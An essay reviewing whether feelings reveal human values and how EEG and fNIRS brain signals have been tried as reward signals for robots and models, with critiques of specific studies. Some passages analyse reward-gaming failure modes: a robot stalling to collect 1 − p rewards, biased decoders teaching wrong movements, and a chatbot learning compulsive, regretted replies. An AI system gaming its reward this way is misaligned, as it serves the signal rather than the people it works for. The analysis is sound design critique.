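Attention can also outlast the reward that trained it. In an experiment by Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis, participants first searched coloured circles for a red or green one. They earned money for correct answers, and usually earned more for one of the two colours. In a later task they had to find the odd shape out. Colour no longer mattered and nobody paid them, but they were slower to find the target when another shape had the colour that used to earn more. The participants presumably never cared about the colour for its own sake, and it was no longer useful to them. In the same way, a former waiter whose employer docked his wages for every breakage might still look up whenever a robot lifts a glass, years after breakages stopped costing him money.

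Phobias are different because something the person cares about does explain the reaction, though an observer could easily misidentify what that is. Sotala describes how a fear of snakes can spread. Someone turns down trips to the zoo for fear of seeing snakes there, then becomes anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever might lead to that. A reinforcement learning agent does something similar when it passes the value of a state back to the states before it. A system that saw this person tense up at lunch with the friend might conclude that they disliked the friend, when in fact they feared snakes.

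Intrusive thoughts can mislead an observer even more badly. A new parent may keep picturing themselves dropping the baby. The image holds their attention because it horrifies them, and it horrifies them because they love the baby. Someone who had only a record of which thoughts held the parent's attention, and who took attention for desire, would wrongly conclude that the parent wanted to drop the baby.

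### Caring without noticing

Few people think about their boiler until it fails. When something valuable delivers exactly what its owner expects, the signed prediction error is zero, however much they would miss it. A reader of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a 2025 essay by John Wentworth that measures values by feelings, objects that a new romantic relationship feels more exciting than the same relationship ten years later, although the later one may be worth far more to the person in it.

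A defender of the argument from attention could reply that caring is a disposition that shows only when something triggers it. Copp and Sobel give the example of a man who breaks off a conversation with his wife to stop their child falling down the stairs. It would be odd for him to explain afterwards that he loves the child, since he would have loved the child just as much if he had never noticed the danger. On this view, the boiler's owner does notice what they care about, but only when it goes wrong.

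That reply seems right, and it implies a limit on what a system can learn from a person's lack of reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 per cent of people who care about a glass notice it when it stands safely in its usual place, and 20 per cent of people who don't care about it also notice it. If the odds that a person cares start out even, their failure to notice the glass lowers the chance only slightly, to 48 per cent. Suppose instead that the robot nudges the glass towards the edge, and that 90 per cent of those who care would react, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Starting from the same even odds, a person who doesn't react has only an 11 per cent chance of caring, provided that they were looking. A robot could therefore learn a lot about what people value by putting their belongings in danger, which is a good reason not to reward it simply for learning.

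Some people also care about things that rarely come to mind when they should. Scanlon imagines a husband who is sure that his wife's interests are important to him but doesn't think of them spontaneously when he makes plans. He knows this, so he reminds himself to consider how she would feel before he commits to anything. Scanlon thinks the wife could reasonably regret that he has to do this. But it would be strange to say that he doesn't care about her when he works so hard to make up for his inattention. An assistant that learned only from his spontaneous reactions would leave her interests out when planning his weekends, which is the mistake he is trying to avoid.

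### When a feeling survives the judgement against it

The husband judges that something matters without feeling it, but people can also feel strongly about things they judge not to matter. Scanlon gives the example of a schoolteacher who wants to keep a pupil out of a leading role in the play because he hates her father, who is his rival. The teacher thinks this is no reason to deny her the part. Yet whenever he thinks of the play, the pleasure her father would get from her having the part strikes him as a reason to keep her out of it. Scanlon calls the way things strike a person a "seeming" and the person's considered verdict an "assessing". In a perfectly rational person, the seeming would disappear once the assessing went against it, but in real people it can persist.

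Philosophers disagree about whether such feelings belong to the person who has them. Frankfurt thinks that, strictly speaking, we shouldn't identify a person with everything that happens in their mind, just as we shouldn't identify them with every movement of their body. Passions such as jealousy and craving have, in his words, "no inherent motivational authority". They can move a person by force, but the person isn't obliged to heed them. On this view, when an addict rejects his craving, it is in a sense no longer part of him, even if it still moves him.

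Scanlon replies that a craving is usually more than an impulse. The addict still sees the relief that the drug would bring as a reason to take it, even while he judges that the reason is not good enough. Scanlon therefore holds that such feelings can reveal something about people who reject them. He imagines a neuroscientist who stimulates a man's brain and makes him briefly hate certain people. We learn nothing interesting about the man from this, because anyone would react the same way. But if she alters him so that he is angry whenever he hears that those people are doing well, Scanlon thinks he has become a worse person, even if he disapproves of his anger, because the content of an attitude matters regardless of its origin.

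This is a persuasive account of what other people may fairly hold against someone, but a household robot has to work out what the person wants it to do. The teacher's colleagues might reasonably think less of him for his recurring resentment. That resentment doesn't show that a machine would serve his values by quietly losing the girl's audition form.

So far, considered judgement looks like the better evidence, and the definition of values as what a person would stand by on reflection supports this, but people are often wrong about themselves. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay by Wentworth and David Lorell, describes someone who thinks they value power even if gaining it does some harm to others. When they get the chance to gain it by stepping on people, they feel much more squeamish than they expected. On reflection, they realise that they would have felt this way at any earlier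 time too, so they have changed their beliefs about their values rather than the values themselves.

Scanlon discusses a similar case of Frankfurt's, from Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Lord Fawn decides to question an estate steward about the behaviour of Fawn's own fiancée. When he tries, "every feeling of his nature" revolts and he cannot go on. Frankfurt and Scanlon agree that the revulsion is not against Fawn's will. It shows what he cares about better than his plan did. On Scanlon's reading, however, Fawn is revolted by having to discuss so intimate a matter with a coarse man of low class. A reader might well think that this reaction reveals a commitment to rank that Fawn ought to reconsider. A reaction can therefore correct a person's view of what they care about without showing whether they should care about it.

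A stated judgement also may not always be more considered than the feeling it defends. Sotala summarises an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which participants heard a story about a brother and sister who slept together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most participants condemned it instantly and then gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning usually comes after the verdict. Someone who asked these people what they valued would have heard their gut reaction presented as an argument.

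Opinions also influence feelings. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes at length, reviews evidence that expecting something to be good can make a person experience it as better than they otherwise would. The price may therefore be a large part of why an owner smiles at an expensive glass. If so, the smile and the owner's stated opinion are not independent evidence that the glass is worth having.

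Whether the reaction or the judgement is the better guide depends on the case. The person who feels squeamish about power should probably trust the feeling, because they had never faced a real case when they formed their earlier opinion of themselves, and because they are disturbed by harm to other people, which they still think matters when they reflect. The smoker should probably distrust the pull of the packet, because they know how nicotine produces it. In both cases the person decides by asking what caused the feeling and whether they would still want to act on it, knowing the cause. A robot that sees only the feeling cannot answer either question for them, but it could ask the person.

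### Building values out of feelings

Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that feelings do more than indicate values. Sotala, writing for designers of "value learners" (hypothetical AI systems that would learn human values and act on them), argues that a person's choices are too crude a definition of those values. In one psychological test, young children point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five, although they understand the rule. A definition based on choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

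Sotala's alternative starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent receives now, and value, which is the reward it can expect from a situation in the long run. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that sum up situations in which a person has received rewards, so the person comes to value them for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of this information as affect, the good or bad feeling that a concept carries. Affect behaves somewhat like such a record. Rats usually dislike intensely salty water, but rats deprived of salt want it before they have tasted it in that state, and they like it when they do.

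Sotala bases the definition on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, and calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. It would exclude the smoker's joyless craving, but not the pleasure of a smoker who thoroughly enjoys each cigarette and still wishes to stop. Sotala suggests treating that wish as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a smoker, which leaves two conflicting feelings and no obvious rule for choosing between them. Sotala proposes that a machine could predict which side would feel right to the person after they had thought it over, but concedes that the result might depend on the order in which they considered their dilemmas. Sotala also says that the framework does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

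Worley, in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, goes further and constructs values out of valence. Carruthers had argued that valence represents value, somewhat as vision represents the world. An animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen without having the concept of thirty, and a person in pain can perceive something as bad without thinking the word. Worley objects that this explains a simple thing, valence, in terms of a complicated one. In Worley's model, many systems in the brain each respond to the perceived state of the world, x, with a valence signal, and the brain combines the signals into a single number:

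V(x) = F(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x))

A person prefers one state to another if its V is higher. Worley likes this approach partly because valence is in theory observable, so finding out what people value would become a problem for neuroscience rather than philosophy. Worley acknowledges that the model describes only someone's preferences at one moment and doesn't explain which values last or which would be best for them to have.

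Worley pictures the signals as coming from something like a large collection of thermostats. Each compares what it senses with a set point, which Worley treats as a prediction, and valence is positive when the error is small. This part of the theory has trouble explaining why people like variety in food or television. Engineers often give learning agents extra reward for reaching states they cannot predict, because it makes them explore, and people might have evolved a similar reward for the same reason. A defender can answer that some of the thermostats are set to expect a certain amount of novelty. But that kind of answer could accommodate almost any taste, and the set points would then provide most of the explanation. The boiler is also a problem for the theory, which implies that a perfectly predictable one should feel wonderful, when in fact it feels like nothing. A version that linked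 good feelings to *falling* error might do better, because it could explain the relief people feel when the heating comes back on.

Jiang (2025) describes valence as an inference about how a situation bears on the self, shaped partly by a person's beliefs, goals and values, and rejects the idea that valence depends only on prediction error. If Jiang is right, Worley has the explanation backwards, because the brain would need to draw on values to compute the valence that is supposed to produce them.

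Charlie Steiner, responding to Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), accepted that the brain plausibly computes a single currency, valence, to rate most decisions, but denied that this makes valence the same thing as human values. Steiner thinks a machine should learn preferences as people talk about them, at a higher level of description. The essay *Valence & Normativity* seems to allow for this. It calls valence the substance from which all desires, preferences and values are built, but adds that understanding how valence works would not explain everything about them.

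Rohin Shah asked whether the project is necessary, since Shah's friends have no theory of human values and Shah would still broadly trust a superintelligent system that resembled them. Worley replied that friends are safe partly because they are not very effective. Worley expected a powerful system to exploit any gap between what people want and what their behaviour suggests, and so thought it worth modelling whatever produces the behaviour. Shah answered that the source of a thing can be harder to model than the thing itself, as people are much easier to predict by studying people than by studying evolution. Worley agreed that this is harder, but expected the easier methods to fail. Shah's point seems strong for a kitchen robot, which could learn where the glasses go without any theory of valence.

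### Feelings as evidence about one's own values

A more cautious proposal distinguishes values from feelings. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, start from the remarks people make when they try something they thought they wanted and are disappointed. These people seem to have held a belief about their own values and revised it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain's reward signals are the evidence for such revisions, and that people weigh them much as they weigh any other evidence.

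One example is a person who eats escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers their estimate of how good the food is. Someone else tells them that escamoles are very healthy, and they raise the estimate again without any new feeling, because they already value health. Finally, the person realizes that they have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth, which would have caused the disgust whatever their values were. They partly reverse the earlier reduction, though they may still feel queasy.

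Statisticians call that last step explaining away. Suppose the person initially sees a 20 per cent chance that their values really count against eating larvae and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that they have a built-in aversion. If either would cause disgust and nothing else would, then feeling disgust raises the first figure to 33 per cent. If they then become certain of the aversion, the figure drops back to 20 per cent, and the disgust is no longer evidence either way about their values.

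*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* says more about what these beliefs are about. Someone watching a computer-generated object on television can learn its shape, although no such object exists anywhere else. In the same sense, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of valuations compactly accounts for their reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the signals might not fit any such account. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is faulty, not that the object has changed. The analogy suggests that someone who feels a drug rush should likewise suspect that the drug has interfered with their reward signal.

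One reader objected that some people don't blame the drug and simply say it is awesome. The reader thought these people differ from those who blame the drug in whether the thought of *themselves taking it* feels good or bad. If so, people decide to discount one feeling because of another. The reply was that a person's model of the world includes a model of themselves, so they can assign different values to the drug and to pursuing it. This makes the two views compatible but doesn't settle which feeling should prevail.

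Wentworth's later essay, *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, is bolder and attracted more criticism. It holds that the "yumminess" a person feels when they imagine something roughly measures how much they value it, and contrasts this with whatever society tells them to value. A reader replied that on reflection he values helping sick friends, yet he mostly feels annoyed when he imagines doing the shopping and driving it over. One could answer that he is imagining the wrong thing, and that the thought of his friend going hungry would move him. But this weakens the test, because someone has to decide which imagined scene counts.

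Another reader asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals. Wentworth answered that the sadist may have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends who would be appalled. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. Explaining away seems to allow a gentler answer, that the sadist's pleasure is a quirk of wiring and not a sign of what they value. But the pleasure might be perfectly consistent, and the theory treats consistency as the mark of a real value. This pleasure differs from the sadist's others because the sadist does not endorse it, and the theory has no separate place for endorsement.

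The same difficulty arises with heroin. A third reader pointed out that the essay describes an addict whose strongest yearning is for heroin in the same way as a gay man in a society that condemns him, as someone with a value his culture disapproves of. Most people would say that the addict has lost sight of his values and that the gay man is right about his. Wentworth says elsewhere in the discussion that drugs can overwrite a person's values, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to treat a drug rush as interference. Perhaps a passing rush distorts the evidence of a person's values, while a settled craving replaces the values themselves. But then even an addict who hates his craving would value heroin, and a machine that served his values would bring him more of it.

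Wentworth and Lorell's account also depends on information that an outside observer usually lacks. The person eating escamoles knows that they enjoyed the taste, that the disgust came only with the word "larvae", and that they feel the same about every insect. A camera would record a smile followed by a wrinkled nose, and someone watching the footage would probably conclude that the food was spoiled.

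## Error-related brain potentials as a training signal

The brain responds to a visible mistake within a fraction of a second, often before the person has pulled a face or said anything, so researchers can usually match the response to one movement of a robot. The cause of a wrinkled nose is harder to identify from footage, because several things may have happened in the seconds before it. Several groups have used the brain response as a reward signal, on the assumption that a machine should avoid whatever provokes it.

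### What the electrodes pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp with electrodes. The response to a single event is a few millionths of a volt, and blinks, muscle movements and other brain activity easily obscure it. Researchers therefore take EEG recordings of many events, align them at the moment each event occurs and average them. Activity with no fixed relation to the event tends to cancel out, leaving the part of the signal that follows the event at the same delay each time. Subtracting the average for correct actions from the average for errors gives the typical shape of an error-related potential (ErrP).

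*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes the brain signal that appears when a person's brain-controlled cursor moves the wrong way. A small positive peak occurs about 200 milliseconds after the movement, followed by a larger negative peak at about 250 milliseconds and a larger positive one at about 320. The signal is strongest over the top of the head, towards the front. It probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps monitor actions.

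The timing of the response depends on how the person finds out about the error. Someone who presses the wrong key in a speed test shows a negative peak 50 to 100 milliseconds after the key press, then a positive one that researchers link to awareness of the mistake. Someone who learns only from feedback that a choice was wrong shows the negative peak 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback appears. Watching another person or a machine make an error produces a similar response, but it tends to be weaker than in someone controlling the machine. A kitchen robot would have to rely on this weaker response, because the person would be watching it rather than controlling it. The response also varies with attention, so it may be weaker still in a person who is reading the newspaper while the robot works.

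Researchers don't always mark the event that provokes the response. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, had ten people steer a cursor between falling blocks with a gamepad. Every few seconds the game bent the cursor's path by 45, 90 or 180 degrees, and players sometimes hit a block. The negative peak came 287 milliseconds after the game bent the path, but the first negative peak came only 2 milliseconds after a collision. That is too soon for a reaction to the impact itself, so the players must have seen it coming. A person watching a robot arm drift towards a wine glass could likewise respond before the arm touches anything. A system that looked for the response only after contact would miss it or attribute it to the wrong movement.

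The same experiment tested whether the signal shows how bad an error is. A decoder could tell deflections from collisions about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it could not tell a 45-degree deflection from a 180-degree one. Spüler and Niethammer suggest that the players may have found all the deflections equally bad, and earlier studies did find that the response varied with the size of the error. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who wants to use the signal as a reward, because a robot should learn much more from dropping a glass than from putting it on the wrong shelf.

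### From a recording to a reward

A robot that learns from individual actions cannot wait for an average over hundreds of them. It needs a decoder that classifies each response separately. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. An amplifier records the EEG while a person watches the machine, and software stamps the time of each action on the recording.
2. A filter keeps the slow fluctuations, often those between 1 and 20 cycles per second, and removes much of the muscle noise and mains hum.
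3. Software cuts out a window of EEG after each action, typically a second or two long.
4. Researchers train a decoder on windows from an experiment in which they arranged the errors themselves, so they know which windows follow one.
5. For each new window the decoder outputs p, the estimated probability that the person saw an error, and a formula such as r = 1 − p converts it into a reward.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy.

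With this formula, an action that gives p = 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that gives p = 0.2 earns 0.8. Most recent systems add the result to a reward that engineers have written for the task:

r_total = r_task + w · r_brain

where the weight w sets how much the brain signal counts.

Using 1 − p as the reward can encourage the robot to stall, because the value is never negative and the robot earns points at each step just for not looking wrong. Suppose p averages 0.2 while the arm hovers harmlessly. A hundred extra steps of hovering would earn 80 points before weighting, which might be more than the robot would gain by finishing the job if finishing ends the episode. Using 0.5 − p cuts the bonus to 30 points, and giving every episode the same length removes the incentive to stall.

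According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, decoders often classify 70 to 80 per cent of single responses correctly. They are usually more accurate on correct actions than on errors, partly because a typical training session contains few errors. A decoder can work as well several months after training as it did at first. The response keeps roughly the same shape from one task to another, although its timing shifts.

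### Cursors and simple robots

The early studies used the ErrP to undo mistakes. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment by Pierre Ferrez and José Millán in which two people moved a cursor by imagining movements. The computer misread about 30 per cent of their commands. When it also checked for an ErrP after each step and moved the cursor back if it detected one, the error rate fell below 9 per cent. False alarms did little harm here because each one undid only a single step.

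Other researchers used the signal to change the machine's later behaviour. Chavarriaga and Millán used brain recordings from six people who had watched a cursor move in steps towards or away from a target. They showed that a program could learn the right direction from imperfectly decoded ErrPs. Iturrate and colleagues then tested this live with two people, who each chose a target for a simulated robot and watched it move. The robot learned the best route to the chosen target in 92 per cent of cases for one person and 75 per cent for the other.

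That experiment was tiny, but it tested the right thing, because the robot had to infer from the brain signal where the person wanted it to go. The wine-glass experiment similarly estimated how much clearance each person preferred. The larger reinforcement learning studies that followed have mostly given the machine its goal in advance and tested whether a brain signal helps the machine reach it sooner.

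### Faster learning in three games

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people as they watched a program play three simple games. In Wobble a cursor moves left or right towards a target, in Catch a cart moves to meet a falling egg, and in Maze the player must reach a fixed goal. The program made a move every 1.5 seconds, and each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game.

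A decoder needs labelled examples of errors, and labelling them requires knowing the right moves. This is a problem if the brain signal is being used because nobody has told the machine what the right moves are. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a decoder on Catch, where the right move is obvious, and used it unchanged on Maze. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct move. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1. On Maze, decoders trained on that game scored 0.89, those trained on Catch scored 0.81, and those trained on a third game, Wobble, scored 0.69. Decoders can therefore transfer between games, but all three games involve watching a shape move around a grid, and a task in a kitchen would differ from Maze much more than Catch does.

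The researchers compared two ways of using the decoder. In the first, a person watched the whole time the program was learning, and the program lost points whenever the decoder found an ErrP. This took about 2,070 judged moves per person on Maze. In the second, the person watched 20 complete games before learning began, and the software used their responses to build a reward function that replaced their feedback during learning. This took about 506 judged moves, or 76 per cent fewer. At 1.5 seconds a move, the first method required about 52 minutes of watching and the second about 13.

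With the shorter method and ten demonstration games, the program also needed roughly half as many practice games as it did with no brain signal. The main reported figure is that it learned 2.25 times as fast. But Maze already had a rule for winning, and the program received a reward when it won, so the five participants gave it hints about how to reach a goal it would have pursued without them.

Xu and colleagues also argue that ErrPs are better than deliberate labels. They asked online workers to press one key when the program made a correct move in a maze and another when it made a wrong one. Among workers who responded to at least half of the moves, the labels were right for 74 per cent of correct moves and 53 per cent of wrong ones at 1.5 seconds a move. At half a second a move, those figures fell to 56 and 22 per cent. These results show that people struggle to rate a fast-moving machine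 by hand. They are weaker evidence that ErrPs are better, because Xu and colleagues compared anonymous crowd workers with volunteers in a laboratory and seem to have counted skipped moves as mistakes. A fairer test would have asked the volunteers to press the keys too.

### A robot that nobody watched

A robot arm with several joints is much harder to train than a cursor. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee trained a simulated arm to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. They compared three rewards. The sparse reward gave points for success and deducted them for collisions. The dense reward added hand-designed points for staying close to an ideal path. The third combined the sparse reward with 1 − p from an ErrP decoder. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 0%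 of attempts with the sparse reward, 39% with the brain signal and 54% with the dense reward.

On those figures, the brain signal provided most of the benefit of a hand-designed reward. However, nobody was watching the simulated arm as it moved. The software instead replayed EEG recordings to the decoder from a 2019 dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng, in which 12 people had watched a real robot make mistakes.

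The meaning of the result therefore depends on which recording played at which moment. If the software selects a recording from just after a real error whenever the arm swings too close to the bottle, the reward will train the arm to keep its distance. But then a programmer must have written a rule for what counts as too close, and the brain signal is a noisy copy of that rule. If the recordings instead play in order, an error response would be as likely after a good movement as after a bad one, and the reward would carry no information about the arm's behaviour.

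Kim, Shin and Lee write that the decoder received "time-aligned epochs" (windows of EEG), but they don't explain how they matched epochs to the arm's errors. Kim (2025) uses the same phrase, also without explanation, in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment. Neither document reports repeating the training with the recordings in random order, which would have been a useful check. If the arm had learned just as well, the improvement could not have come from what the recordings showed about errors, and might have come from a side effect such as more varied exploration.

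If the software did match the recordings to the arm's errors, which is the most favourable reading, the experiment shows that a learning algorithm can cope with a reward as unreliable as a real ErrP decoder produces. That is useful to know, especially because the decoders' accuracy varied a lot from person to person, with most between 70 and 90 per cent. But the experiment still contains no information about what anyone wanted this arm to do.

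The follow-up *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, November 2025) used the same dataset with an arm that had to reach past obstacles. It changed the brain reward to 0.5 − p and tried five weights.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
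| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

A moderate weight seems to help, but the arm did worse with the heaviest weight than with no brain signal. The researchers think that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. The arm also had the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5, and they suggest that heavy weights might suit robots that must be safe. This seems optimistic, because the drop in average collisions, from 2.54 to 1.86, is small next to the spread of about 15, and an arm that rarely gets far has fewer chances to hit things.

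The success rates also vary widely. If the ± figures are standard deviations, they are close to the largest possible for these averages, which means that most evaluations ended in nearly complete success or nearly complete failure. Whether chance could explain the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 depends on the number of independent training runs. The rise would be about two standard errors if each figure came from 60 runs (12 people with five runs each), but little more than half of one if it came from five.

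The best weight also differed between the two studies. In the pick-and-place task it was 0.7, the heaviest the researchers tried. The tasks and formulas differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone setting up a new robot could not look up the right value. On the matching problem, Kim, Shin and Jang write that the epochs "are streamed sequentially", which sounds more like playing the recordings in order, and they again give no rule for matching epochs to the arm's errors.

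### Blood flow as feedback

EEG is sensitive to movement, which is a problem if the person wants to cook while the robot tidies. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow, tolerates movement better. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used fNIRS to record 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When people watched, the program began each attempt by playing well, but could switch at a random point to playing badly for the rest of the attempt.

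Decoders distinguished good play from bad with an average F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With three grades of play they scored 0.46, compared with 0.33 for guessing. But decoders trained on some people performed close to chance on others, scoring between 0.44 and 0.54 for two grades. After extra training on about a fifth of the new person's data, the scores rose to between 0.52 and 0.57. A new user would therefore need a calibration session and would still get a decoder only slightly better than guessing.

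Even the better scores may slightly overstate how well the decoders work. The decoders used windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started every 1 to 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If some neighbours ended up in the training set and others in the test set, a decoder could score well partly because it was tested on data it had been trained on. Boredom may have lowered the scores, since participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring" and may not have reacted much.

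Blood flow also responds 5 to 7 seconds late. In the games that Xu and colleagues used, the program would have made three to five more moves by then. A signal this slow seems better suited to judging a whole attempt than a single move. The researchers tested neither use, because they trained decoders but no agent.

### Reading satisfaction with an image

A brain signal can also steer a system without retraining it. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had ten people judge 130 images each. Participants read a prompt, saw the image a model had made from it and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They then rated the image again, and the researchers discarded trials where the two ratings disagreed. The best decoder used EEG recorded shortly before the button press and identified satisfaction with 80.7 per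 cent accuracy on a set with equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied trials.

That is a good result for EEG, but it excludes trials in which the person could not decide or changed their mind, as real users often will. The decoder also read a two-second window that ended 0.3 seconds before a button press, and the researchers developed the system for people who may be unable to press a button. Without the press, the system would have to detect when the person had reached a verdict.

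The researchers then used the decoder to decide when to revise an image. Whenever it estimated less than a 50 per cent chance that the person was satisfied, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator made a new image. The share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 per cent for GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3 to 28 per cent for the older Stable Diffusion XL. But these figures only compare the final images with the first ones. The language model might have improved the images just as much by rewriting every prompt a few times without any EEG. Ratings rose steadily with each round of rewriting, which fits both explanations equally well. A comparison with the same number of rewrites and no decoder would have shown whether the decoder helped.

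### Training foundation models on brain data

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain data on a much larger scale, to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. People who rate a chatbot's replies would wear an EEG cap or lie in a brain scanner while they did so. Donoso calls this reinforcement learning from human brain, and suggests that training should maximise the average of

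r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the user's message, y is the model's reply, r is the usual prediction of how people would rate the reply, and B is a signal from brain regions involved in valuing things, weighted by α. The last term, already common in chatbot training, penalises the new policy π for moving too far from the original policy π₀. Nobody can scan a person for every reply a model produces in training, so another model would have to predict B from the available recordings.

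Donoso's paper is theoretical. Its most attractive suggestion, a modest one, is to use brain signals to estimate how confident a rater is and to give hesitant ratings less weight. Adding the brain signals directly to the reward is riskier. Donoso considers some valuation signals more objective because they arise automatically, but cravings arise automatically too. A chatbot rewarded for activity in the brain's reward regions might learn to produce replies that people find hard to stop reading and later regret starting.

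Donoso also endorses the sensible test that brain data are worth collecting if they cost less than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour cannot reveal. Scanning a rater's brain is not cheaper than having the rater click a mouse, so the proposal depends on brain data containing extra information. Donoso cites the image-generation experiment as possible early evidence for the approach. But in that experiment the decoder learned to predict a verdict that participants also gave by pressing a button. The experiment showed that EEG can partly replace a rating when a person cannot give one, but it did not show that EEG adds information to the rating.

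### When most actions are right

Most of these accuracy figures come from experiments in which errors were common. Santaniello and colleagues, Spüler and Niethammer, and Zhang and colleagues all balanced their data so that each class was about the same size. A useful household robot would make far fewer mistakes, so at the same accuracy, a larger share of the errors detected would be false alarms.

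Suppose a decoder flags 80 per cent of errors (its sensitivity) and leaves 80 per cent of correct actions unflagged (its specificity). If 10 per cent of the robot's actions are wrong, then out of 1,000 actions the decoder flags 80 of the 100 errors and 180 of the 900 correct actions. Only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31 per cent, are right. If 2 per cent of actions are wrong, the decoder flags 16 of the 20 errors and 196 of the 980 correct actions, and 8 per cent of the flags are right.

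The same decoder's error flags therefore become less reliable as the robot improves. When the robot gets half its actions wrong, four out of five flags are correct. Once it gets only one action in fifty wrong, most flags are false alarms, and a robot that treated every flag as a real error would start to unlearn correct actions.

Real decoders can do much worse than this one. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a study in which nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated, and made errors on between 0.4 and 3.6 per cent of keystrokes. The decoder had a sensitivity of 69 per cent and a specificity of 52 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent of the keystrokes it flagged would be errors.

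It also matters whether the system knows when an error could have happened. In most experiments, the decoder examines a window that starts at a known event. But a robot arm moves continuously, and a person might object to it at any moment. When Spüler and Niethammer ran a decoder over the whole recording of their game, it flagged 44 per cent of the seconds in which the cursor's path was bent and 25 per cent of the seconds in which nothing was wrong. If one second in fifty contained an error, only about 3.5 per cent of the flagged seconds would contain one.

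One remedy is to use the decoder's probability and not a yes-or-no flag, so that a doubtful response has less effect than a clear one. But the probability has to allow for how rare errors are. A decoder that trained on equal numbers of errors and correct actions in effect assumes that half of all actions are wrong. If q is the true proportion, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] · [q / (1 − q)]

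If 2 per cent of actions are wrong, an output of 0.8 then means an 8 per cent chance of error. The formula r = 1 − p would give that action a reward of 0.2, as if it were probably a mistake. Using the corrected probability would give it 0.92.

Repeated observations help more. Each flag from the 80 per cent decoder multiplies the odds of an error by four. If the robot repeats an action and gets a flag each time, the probability that the action is wrong rises from 8 per cent after one flag to 25 per cent after two, 57 per cent after three and 84 per cent after four. This assumes that the decoder's mistakes are independent. That is doubtful if the same person watches the same movement, because someone who wrongly believes that the robot is about to drop the glass may well believe it all four times.

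A program can learn from a mediocre decoder because reinforcement learning uses repeated observations. Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time for both correct and wrong actions, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when the decoder doesn't flag an error and 0 when it does. A correct action then gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, however rare errors are. The noise shrinks the difference from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning, but the better action still has the higher average reward. The low reliability of single flags is therefore a bigger problem for a robot that stops or undoes something at every flag than for one that learns slowly from thousands of them.

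Averaging works only if the decoder's mistakes fall evenly across actions, and they probably don't. Xu and colleagues found a small gap in Maze, where their decoder detected 77 per cent of the errors in which the program moved to a wrong square and 72 per cent of those in which it wrongly stayed put. Nine of the ten errors that were easiest to detect involved a move. If a decoder raised a false alarm after 85 per cent of a robot's quick, correct movements and detected 80 per cent of its slow, incorrect ones, the robot would learn to prefer the incorrect movements, however many responses it averaged.

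The method that Xu and colleagues used to build a reward function from 20 games also tolerates some wrong labels. It uses the same kind of choice model as Jeon and colleagues, in which π, the probability of a move, rises exponentially with Q, how good the person thinks the move is. The software searches for the Q that maximises the sum of π for every move the decoder did not flag and 1 − π for every move it did. Each label adds at most 1 to the total, so a single false flag cannot outweigh many correct labels. For two participants whose decoders were 71 and 78 per cent accurate, the program learned faster with this method than with a simple neural network trained to reproduce the labels.

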